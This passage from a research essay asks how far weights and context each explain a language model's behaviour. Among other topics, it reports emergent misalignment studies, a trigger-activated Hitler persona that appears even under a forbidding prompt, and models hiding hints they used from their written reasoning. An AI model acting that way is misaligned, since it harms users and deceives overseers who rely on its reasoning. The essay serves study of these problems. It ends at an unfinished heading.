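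Models that can use tools also have the easier option of writing an interpreter and running it. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict steps of test runs, it wrote its own MicroPy interpreter in Python and ran that. It matched 72.6 per cent of 996 steps, and its errors came from places where its interpreter differed from the real one. In such a case, the interpreter is conventional software that the model has written, and it is in neither the weights nor the activations.

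### Rules in the prompt and habits in the weights

A model that runs Python from its prompt takes the program from the context but learned the rules of Python in training. The 6502 is similar, since its instruction set is wired into the chip. A more flexible interpreter would also take the rules of the language from the context, as Gemini did with its 2,027 rules.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested this directly. They gave models short programs in a small C-like language and a formal statement of its rules, then asked for the final values of the variables. In one variation, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which the models would rarely have seen. The table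 gives the percentage of correct answers when the rules describe the language in fine detail.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

All five models could use rules from the prompt, or they would have failed with the unfamiliar symbols. Most had much more trouble when a rule in the prompt contradicted a meaning they had learned in training. DeepSeek-Qwen's weights almost completely determined what + meant, even when the prompt redefined it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that this is not a limit of language models in general, but its score on large, computer-generated programs still fell from 69 per cent with the usual meanings to 39 per cent with the swapped ones. When Thimmaiah and colleagues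 asked for a record of every rule and intermediate value, no model got more than 35 per cent of the records entirely right, even for the simpler programs.

Length is only part of the explanation. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task with a very short answer, which is whether a program will run or break a rule, for example by dividing by zero. The open coding models tested still tended to fall back on what they had learned in training, and they did especially badly when the rules in the prompt gave symbols new meanings.

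A model can have these failures and still interpret ordinary Python, just as the 6502 is an interpreter even though its instruction set is fixed. But a researcher who has read both the rules and the program in a prompt may predict the wrong behaviour, because the weights can override the rules.

### Learning procedures in frozen weights

Many contexts contain examples or a record of what has happened so far, rather than a program. A network can still infer from them how to behave. Training a network to learn new tasks this way is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Learning from such a context is a weaker case than interpreting a program, because the context provides experience instead of instructions.

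A clear example is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a method for reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. One of its test problems was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with its own unknown chance of paying out. A player with a limited number of pulls has to try enough arms to find a good one and then keep pulling it.

Duan and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many randomly generated bandits. The network carries a vector called its hidden state from each pull to the next and receives its last action and reward as input. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights across bandits. While the network plays any one bandit, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. Duan and colleagues describe the weights as encoding a fast learning algorithm and the activations as storing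 that algorithm's state.

A much simpler network than theirs shows how this works. It plays a bandit with two arms, left and right, and its hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0. After each pull, the network updates h by a fixed rule:

new h = 1 × old h + input

The input is +1 if the left arm paid or the right arm did not, and −1 if the right arm paid or the left arm did not. The network then chooses the left arm with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), which is 50 per cent when h is 0 and rises towards 100 per cent as h grows. Its six weights, which stay fixed during play, are four for the possible inputs, one for carrying over h, and the 2 in the probability formula.

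| Pull | First history | h | Chance of left next | Second history | h | Chance of left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 50% | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | left pays | 1 | 88% | left fails | −1 | 12% |
| 2 | left pays | 2 | 98% | right pays | −2 | 2% |
| 3 | left fails | 1 | 88% | right fails | −1 | 12% |
| 4 | left pays | 2 | 98% | right pays | −2 | 2% |

After four pulls, the same six weights produce opposite policies because h differs. A researcher could tell which arm the network is more likely to choose from the number h, but not from the weights alone. The weights would still show that the network starts out equally likely to choose any arm, becomes more likely to choose arms that have given rewards, and gives old and new rewards equal influence. From this, the researcher could predict that on a bandit with one good arm and one bad one, the network will probably settle on the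 good one.

The networks that Duan and colleagues trained were far more capable than this. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, choosing at random earned 49.9 rewards on average, and the trained network earned 83.5. The Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for such problems, earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned only 438.9, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it caught up with the index. So weights for a better learning procedure existed but reinforcement learning had not found them, which is a small example of the gap between the first two premises of the argument.

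The network learned to learn because the best arm changed from one training bandit to the next, so storing a fixed choice in the weights would not have worked. MicroPy's random programs had the same effect.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang and colleagues took the same approach with another type of recurrent network. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), both groups' networks came close to the best known algorithms on simple tasks. Wang and colleagues suggested that harder tasks may require more memory than an ordinary recurrent network has. A transformer has this additional memory in its stored keys and values.

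Later work by Wang and others proposed that the brain learns in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment by Hattori and colleagues on a task in which the better choice keeps switching. In a region of the prefrontal cortex, learning from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session depended on the neurons' ongoing activity. At least some quick learning therefore seems to leave the connections unchanged, which complicates Sejnowski's remark that the brain's software is its hardware.

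### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argue that when a transformer learns from its context, it uses gradient descent, the same method developers use to train networks. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a learner's numbers in the direction that most reduces its error.

A short calculation shows how an attention layer could do this. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new number x, and the task is to predict the matching y. A simple learner predicts w × x and starts with w = 0. If it measures its error as half the sum of (w × xᵢ − yᵢ)², then one step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to

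w = η × (sum of xᵢ × yᵢ)

and the prediction for x becomes

w × x = sum of (η × xᵢ × x) × yᵢ

The last line has the form of attention. The new x is the query, each xᵢ is a key and each yᵢ is a value, and the layer sums the values weighted by their matching scores. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) with η = 0.2, w is 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, so the prediction for x = 4 is 12. For the pairs (1, −1) and (2, −2), w is −1 and the prediction for the same x is −4. The layer's own weights are the same in both cases, and w exists only implicitly, in the activations.

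The example also shows why it is hard to establish which algorithm a network uses. The formula for the best-fitting line through the origin, the sum of xᵢyᵢ divided by the sum of xᵢ², also gives w = 3 for the first two pairs. A researcher who saw only the network's answers could not tell whether it had taken a step of gradient descent or used that formula. The calculation establishes that attention can carry out a step of learning, but not that language models learn from their contexts this way. Their attention layers convert scores into shares that add up to one, a step the calculation leaves out, and fitting a line is much simpler than working out from two pairs of words that the task is to translate "house" into French.

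Other networks have to infer a program instead of a line. Xu and colleagues contrast their own network with one that Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained on the output of random programs run on a universal machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues' network never sees the programs and has to predict the next symbol from the output so far. Training on a universal machine's output does not make the network itself a universal machine.

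### Five levels from fixed function to universal machine

The trained networks in this section all depend on their context, but to very different degrees. They can be grouped into five levels by what the context contributes.

| Level | What the context contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | only data to process | a network that labels photographs |
| Task selector | a choice among tasks stored in the weights | a language model that picks up from two pairs of words that it should translate into French |
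| In-context learner | experience from which the network works out what to do | the bandit players of Duan and colleagues |
| Interpreter of a restricted language | explicit instructions, but only of certain kinds or for short runs | a language model that runs short Python programs by writing out the steps |
| Universal machine | any program | Percepta's constructed network, within the limits of its memory and precision |

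The boundary between the second and third levels is often hard to find. A model that continues "house" with "maison" may have learned the task from the examples, or the examples may only have picked out a task it already knew. Picking out a known task takes very little information from the context, since ten bits are enough to choose among 1,000 stored tasks. The bandit players are a clearer case of learning, because each bandit's payout probabilities were random, so the weights could not have contained them.

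The MicroPy network belongs at the upper end of the fourth level. Its language is universal, and if the network is accurate on every program that fits into its context, it is a universal machine in the same practical sense as a real computer. Such accuracy follows from how the builders of Percepta's network calculated its weights, whereas the evidence for MicroPy is a perfect score on six tasks. The MicroPy network made mistakes after narrower training, so it may not handle every untested case.

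Gemini 1.5 Pro reaches the fifth level with the 2,027-rule prompt because Schuurmans and colleagues checked every rule. A 4-gram table can reach the same level, so a high level doesn't indicate usefulness or intelligence. Reasoning models are far more useful than either, but Chen and colleagues' measurements put them at the fourth level, where they execute short runs well and long runs less reliably.

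A single language model can also be at several levels at once. DeepSeek-Qwen is an interpreter when it runs an ordinary program from its prompt. But when the prompt redefines + as subtraction and the model adds anyway, its weights have fixed the meaning of +, and in this respect it is little more than a fixed function.

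## Behaviour stored in the weights

DeepSeek-Qwen gives + a fixed meaning, which counts against premise 4, the claim that the program fixes the behaviour that matters. A language model's weights contain words such as "maison" and skills such as writing Python. They also contain dispositions, which are tendencies to act a certain way whatever the task, such as refusing to help with weapons or agreeing with the user.

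Critics of premise 4 can point out that dispositions are often what people most want to understand. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice to people who ask how to earn money. A researcher who read only the contexts would find ordinary questions and no program specifying dangerous advice. Giving that advice would be stored behaviour, meaning behaviour that the weights produce across many contexts without such a program.

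### A two-way test

To test whether a behaviour comes from the weights or the context, researchers can give the same context to models with different weights, then give different contexts to a model with fixed weights.

The sign that a behaviour is stored in the weights is that changing them adds or removes it across many contexts that do not mention it, while the model's other abilities stay intact. A change in the output is not enough to show this. Swapping the stack machine's rules for ADD and MUL makes both example programs print 7, but the rule table does not store the number 7, and the same swap would have other effects with other programs or inputs.

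| Result of the test | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| It changes with the weights and is the same in every context | the weights |
| It changes with the context and is the same for all weights that can follow the context | the context |
| It appears only when certain weights meet certain contexts | both together |

### Same questions, different weights

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect that suits the first half of the test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the original design in *Conditional misalignment*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that has security flaws, which the user did not request and the reply does not mention.

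The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash or called for the eradication of humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code.

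Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure replies, but paired with requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned on the ordinary questions. The second control shows that training a model to write insecure code is not enough to cause the effect.

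Later studies found it after many other kinds of narrow training, at very different rates. A second language model usually judges each answer for coherence and alignment, which here means how well it fits human values.

| Training data | Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 168 unrelated prompts, 8 answers each | 26.8% |
| Financial | the same | 34.5% |
| Sports | the same | 27.3% |
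| Aesthetic preferences | 8 questions, 150 answers each | 5.9% of coherent answers |
| Scatological preferences | the same | 4.5% of coherent answers |

The first three rates come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) and the other two from *Position* (2026), which points out that its preference data contained nothing malicious. Even at the highest rate, about two-thirds of the answers were not misaligned, so the training produced a tendency rather than a fixed rule.

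The rates are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the judge and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a more careful test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. They also measured the models' general ability, because a damaged model can give bad answers even if its dispositions haven't changed. For twelve of the data sets, they trained a control on the same prompts with harmless replies. These controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the training replies must have caused the change.

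Domingues and colleagues also found that models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways. They cite earlier work in which training on insecure code led models to seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led them to make directly harmful recommendations.

The effect may be less robust than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggested that part of it may be an artefact of the data and the evaluation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote conversations as code, and code as conversations, without changing the content. The code versions produced 52.5 per cent fewer misaligned answers on average. These results make it doubtful that narrow training reliably gives a model a malicious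 character. They do not undermine the first half of the test, because the questions were the same before and after training, so only a change in the weights can explain the new answers.

### Same weights, different contexts

Changing the context can produce similar behaviour. Li and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on insecure code with an unaltered model that was either told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. They used 2,000 prompts from real chats, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

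They also measured how close each prompt was to the insecure code data by comparing the activations each produced in the unaltered model. A correlation near −1 between distance and score means that answers became steadily less harmful as prompts became less like the training data, and one near 0 means there was no such trend. The table gives averages over four models.

| Source of the misbehaviour | Average score | Correlation with distance |
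|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The instruction had a larger effect than the fine-tuning, so a program in the context can certainly control this behaviour. After fine-tuning, misbehaviour was strongest near the training data and faded with distance in all four models. But with the instruction, the correlation averaged near zero and ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data in a predictable way and is not a switch to a generally evil persona.

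Dubiński and colleagues combined both halves of the test. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with a cue that resembled the training data. For these models, the cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. For the control models, it was a note that the answer was for a class. Neither cue asked for anything harmful. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from GPT-4.1.

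| Training data | Plain questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | near 0 | near 0 |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near 0 | 7.1 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

In the last three rows, the bad behaviour needs both the altered weights and the cue. Like the word pairs that lead a model to translate into French, the cue selects something the weights already hold. The second row also shows that the original control models had seemed harmless because nobody had asked them questions with the right cue.

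The cue can even be an instruction that forbids the behaviour, so a researcher who reads the prompt as a program may predict the opposite of what the model does. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the finished model almost never gave its name as Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt, it nearly always did. It also did so at a substantial rate when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rate varied greatly between training runs.

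Premise 4 therefore fails for at least some behaviour that safety researchers care about. It can still hold for the shop that wants to know whether its model will apply the refund rules in the prompt, provided nothing in the weights overrides them.

### Two megabytes against eight gigabytes

Another argument for the importance of the weights is that they are much larger than any context. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A context of a million tokens therefore carries at most 16.6 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. Four billion weights of 16 bits each take up 8 gigabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much.

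Both figures are upper limits. If a model can predict a text well enough to encode it in 3 bits per token, as in the earlier example, a million tokens carry only about 0.4 megabytes. Weights may also need less space than they occupy, since researchers have trained language models whose weights each take one of only three values. Four billion such weights would hold at most 0.8 gigabytes, still almost 400 times the limit for the context.

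A short prompt can produce rich behaviour because it draws on information stored in the weights. "Write a sonnet about the French Revolution" is about ten tokens long, so it carries at most 170 bits. It cannot contain the rhyme scheme of a sonnet, the events of 1789 or the grammar of English. The weights supply all of these, much as a software library supplies the sorting code when a programmer writes "sort".

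But which part best explains a behaviour depends on the alternative the behaviour is compared with, not on the part's size. In a library of a million books, a 20-bit catalogue number can identify any book. The number explains why a visitor borrowed *Moby-Dick* and not *Emma*, but not how *Moby-Dick* ends. Similarly, the word pairs in the context explain why a model writes "maison" and not "HOUSE", while the weights explain why it writes "maison" and not "jardin".

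The size of a context limits how much it can specify. If a behaviour draws on a gigabyte of facts that cannot be compressed much further, a 2-megabyte context cannot have supplied most of them.

### A program in the weights beside its interpreter

The weights can even hold an explicit program. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Tiberiu Musat, describes a looped transformer that works this way, as part of a proof about weight decay, a common training technique that repeatedly shrinks a network's weights and usually helps it perform well on new data.

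The theorem concerns looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes some function, and let the weight norm be the sum of |w|ᵖ over all the weights w, for a fixed p of at least 1. Then, as K grows,

smallest possible weight norm ÷ δᵖ ≈ K ÷ log₂K

If every non-zero weight equals δ, the left side is the number of non-zero weights. The theorem then implies that a network needs about K ÷ log₂K non-zero weights to compute the function.

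Each non-zero weight can represent many bits, even if it can have only one value, because its position in the matrix also carries information. For example, there are 560 ways to place three non-zero weights in a matrix with four rows and four columns, so the choice of placement carries about 9 bits, or 3 per weight. Each position carries more information in a larger matrix with a higher proportion of zeros.

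One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing the position and value of every non-zero weight and adding a fixed simulator. With N non-zero weights, each position takes about log₂N bits. The resulting program cannot be shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour, so this sets a minimum number of non-zero weights.

The other half turns a program into a network by writing it as a pattern of zeros and δs in a matrix. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time. Suppose the current column is (δ, 0, δ) and the circuit needs the third entry. It adds δ to that entry and subtracts δ from all three, which gives (0, −δ, δ). It then replaces negative numbers with zero and sums the entries. The sum is δ, so the circuit reads a 1. For the second entry, the same steps give a sum of zero, so it reads a 0. After reading the whole program into the context, the network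 runs it with a fixed interpreter that is also in the weights.

A researcher who has these weights also has the program, but must decode it. Examining the matrix one weight at a time reveals only that each weight stores part of a string. To learn what the string does, the researcher has to find the circuit that reads it, extract the bits in the right order and work out the interpreter's instruction set. Similarly, someone who mapped all the wiring of a 6502 processor with a game cartridge soldered onto it would still have to read the game's code.

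The theorem covers the smallest possible weights, and Musat does not analyse whether training finds them, so it does not show that trained networks look like this. Networks with a different design might also have equally small weights. The formula is accurate only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, it gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix in the proof has about 375,000.

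Engineers have also stored programs in weights on purpose. In *Program-as-Weights* (2026), Zhang and colleagues use one model as a compiler to turn a task definition into a small set of additional weights, which serve as the program. A fixed model with 0.6 billion weights acts as the interpreter and applies the program to each input, so the interpreter and the program are separate sets of weights.

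### Splitting weights into simple pieces

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* (2026) describes a way to look for behaviour in a network's weights. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices that add up to the original. Each rank-one matrix responds to a single pattern in its input and adds a single pattern to its output.

Many sets of pieces have the right sum, so the method looks for one in which each prompt needs as few pieces as possible. The piece that stores the capital of France, for instance, should be removable when the text is about cooking. A second network predicts which pieces a prompt needs. The method then searches for ways to change the model's behaviour by removing the other pieces, and trains the pieces until such removals have little effect.

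Goodfire applied this to a language model with 67 million weights and found about 10,000 pieces in its 24 matrices. Many were active in recognisable situations, including one that responded to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". When the researchers changed that piece's output to the letter "o", the model began to predict shocked faces after all such eyes, without further training. They also traced how the model continues "the princess lost" with "her" and not "his". Some pieces carry information about gender forward from "princess", while others respond to the verb and favour pronouns such as "her".

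The emoticon edit is good evidence that the piece does what the researchers thought, because they predicted the result of changing it. However, the edit had somewhat more side effects than ordinary fine-tuning, and Goodfire expects the method to need further work before it suits larger models. The decomposition lists parts, but explaining a disposition such as emergent misalignment would require knowing how the many parts involved work together.

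### Large weights that do nothing useful

Weights can also be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They multiplied its matrices together to get about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one recognisable unit on another, such as an input token's effect on the probability of an output token.

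The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest of the virtual weights that link "IN" directly to possible next tokens is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The network represents thousands of tokens and features with vectors of only 256 numbers, so connections inevitably interfere with one another. Training leaves this mistake in place because other parts of the network outweigh it.

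Turner, Wu and Batson measured two properties of each weight to separate useful connections from accidental ones. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions become without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. A weight's size predicted neither well. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. A single weight often helps with some tokens and hurts with others.

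Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights lowered the probability the model gave to the correct token by only about 1 per cent on average. But the remaining 30 per cent still amount to roughly 99 million, over 30 times the number of weights in the original network. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that different basic units, rather than better filtering, would give a simpler description.

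Their measurements also required running the model on hundreds of millions of tokens of text. From the weights alone, the link between "IN" and "utions" looks important, but it never helps on the training data. Goodfire's method likewise needs prompts to determine which pieces matter. So researchers may need to know which contexts a model usually receives to recognise even a behaviour that is stored in its weights.

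### Explaining networks without running them

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested how much a reader can learn about a network without running it. The reader, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, had to explain small networks from their weights. For larger networks, it could use Python to multiply weight matrices but could not run the networks on any input. Kundu wrote the grading rules in advance and repeated most tests several times.

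| What Claude had to identify | Correct attempts | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Atari game a network plays | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| The control task a network performs | 13 of 40 | a well-known task with the same number of inputs and actions |
| The shape an image generator draws | 9 of 15 | handwritten digits |
| The language of a text model's training data | 5 of 15 | English |
| The part of a text model that copies repeated sequences | 15 of 15 | none |
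| Which of two models always agrees with the user | 6 of 6 | none |

Claude also recognised that all ten of Kundu's control networks were untrained, so it was not inventing an explanation for every set of numbers.

Claude was good at finding mechanisms inside the networks. In the text models, it worked out how attention heads in different layers combine to copy a repeated sequence, although it sometimes named other heads that did little copying. It was much worse at inferring what data a network was trained on. It answered "English" for all the text models, including those trained on Python code and on Japanese in Latin letters. Some of its correct answers also relied on prior knowledge. It could identify which bytes of the Atari's memory a network used, but it recognised Pong and Breakout largely because it already knew what those bytes mean in each game.

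These failures may not reflect general limits of weight reading. In the earlier study that Kundu repeated, Takehi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra named the training language correctly in all six attempts. It failed all four attempts to identify the agreeable model from weights alone, while Claude identified it every time. The two studies used mostly different networks, and Claude had the model's vocabulary, which may have made the agreeable model easier to identify.

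Kundu also asked Claude to repair a network that had to drive a weak car up a hill. The car has to rock back and forth to build up speed, but the network always pushed right and never reached the top. Claude diagnosed the problem correctly, and all five of its edits raised the success rate from zero to at least 99.9 per cent. The edits worked by adding a standard solution, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving, and letting it override what the network had learned. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the reader understood the original mechanism in detail.

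The test with the agreeable models is closest to the problem of finding a stored disposition. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of language models with 270 million weights each, training one model in each pair to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude calculated how strongly each attention head would copy answer labels such as "A" or "3", and chose the model whose late heads copied them more strongly as the agreeable one.

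The evidence is limited, because there were only three pairs and the supposedly honest models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Claude also knew which disposition to look for and had a second model for comparison. A researcher given only the weights of the model trained on insecure code would have neither advantage and no obvious reason to check how it answers questions about making money.

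## Reading the program in the context and activations

When the program comes from the context, researchers can look for it there instead of in the weights. This may be easier, because a prompt is usually ordinary text, and a person can read two pages of instructions in a few minutes but can't read a hundred billion weights. Notes and reasoning that a model writes down and uses later are usually readable too.

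How far this reply goes depends on how much of the program is really text.

| Case | Example | What a reader finds in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states the task | a request to translate "house" into French | the program |
| The prompt only implies the task | "sea" with "mer", "bread" with "pain", then "house" | examples, but no rule |
| The computation never appears as text | a model works out which state Dallas is in before it names that state's capital | the question and the answer |

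### Prompts and written reasoning

The optimist's case is strongest when the prompt states the task. Percepta's network is the clearest example, because its context begins with a list of instructions that each have one exact meaning. English prompts are less exact, but a person can usually understand the task from them.

Reading a prompt recovers the program as somebody wrote it, but the model may do something else, because its weights determine how it interprets the words. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen kept treating + as addition after its prompt had redefined the symbol. To predict what the model will do, a researcher also needs to know something about the interpreter.

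Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in text before the final answer. This text can contain both program and state. A plan to check the date of purchase and then look up the refund rule is a short program the model writes for itself, while the running answers in the parity example are state. The text should also be informative because, in an ordinary transformer, a calculation with more consecutive steps than one forward pass can hold has to pass through it.

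OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety, and said it would still miss some misbehaviour.

A chain of thought may also leave out things that influenced the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether a model that used a hint also mentioned it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but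 no mention of the hint that changed it.

The hint test may overstate the problem. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

### Tasks that examples only imply

When a prompt contains only examples, the network has to form the rule internally. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector can encode much of that rule.

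Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model continues with "Yellow". To isolate the rule, they replaced the final question with a dummy, "Plum →", and copied the middle-layer vector at the last arrow. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without the examples and, at the same layer, replaced the arrow's vector with the copy. If the model still wrote "Yellow", the copied vector must have carried the task, because nothing else about the examples had reached the second run.

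Across 18 tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. Without the vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and the vector of another. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for turning letters into capitals, the model produced capitals 77 per cent of the time. The model mostly followed the vector rather than the visible examples, so a researcher who read only the prompt would have predicted the wrong task.

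In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the vector to specific attention heads. They ran a model on many prompts for a task and averaged each head's output. Then they shuffled the answers in the example prompts to remove the rule. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest average effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task.

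The table shows the effect of adding function vectors about a third of the way through the layers. It gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six tasks, on questions that the model gets right when it sees ten proper examples.

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-J | no examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |
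| Llama 2 (70B) | no examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the English–French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours", although the sentence contained no instruction to use French.

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference, the name one part of a program uses to call another. The vector triggers a procedure but does not perform it. They found that adding it in the late layers has much less effect, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the procedure. A researcher who finds the vector has therefore recovered one line of a program, "call the translation procedure", while the procedure, including the word "maison", is still in the weights. The ten heads, by contrast, are part of the interpreter, because they carry the vectors for many tasks.

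Some of these calls can even be combined by arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues computed

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

and used the result as the vector for a fourth task, whose answer here is Paris. On lists of countries, GPT-J got 60 per cent right with this vector, compared with 32 per cent when it saw ten examples. But the same arithmetic for translating the last item into French gave only 6 per cent, against 45 per cent with examples. Function vectors behave a little like a language with parts that combine, though not reliably.

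Later work found firmer limits. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted vector acts like a single example made from a weighted mixture of the originals. This matters for tasks that run in both directions. Suppose the task is to swap a and b, represented by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that the network predicts by the attention calculation described earlier, in which each example contributes its output in proportion to how well its input matches the new input.

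| Examples available | Prediction for a | Prediction for b |
|---|---|---|
| a → b and b → a | (0, 1), which is b | (1, 0), which is a |
| their average, (½, ½) → (½, ½) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

After averaging, the network can no longer distinguish the two inputs. No other single example would help, because all the predictions would be multiples of one output vector. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on such two-way mappings, and they did fail in real language models. Inserting several vectors instead of one improved results across a range of tasks.

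In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied when the vectors appear in three Gemma models. A simple classifier could use the activations at almost any formatting token after the first example to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. But a vector that could make the model perform the task elsewhere was usually present only at the colon just before an answer. So detecting a task in the activations does not necessarily locate the part that drives the behaviour.

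Two counting tasks hardly transferred. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking intermediate results, which a single vector from one layer may not capture. Vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the examples gave. When a prompt combined several different subtasks, the vector at the colon covered only the first. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still describes the recovery from an inserted vector as partial.

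These failures fit the idea of a function reference. A reference is enough when the weights already hold the procedure, as they do for capitals and antonyms. Tasks with several steps and a running count are more like ordinary programs, and the method recovers much less on them.

### Computation that never becomes text

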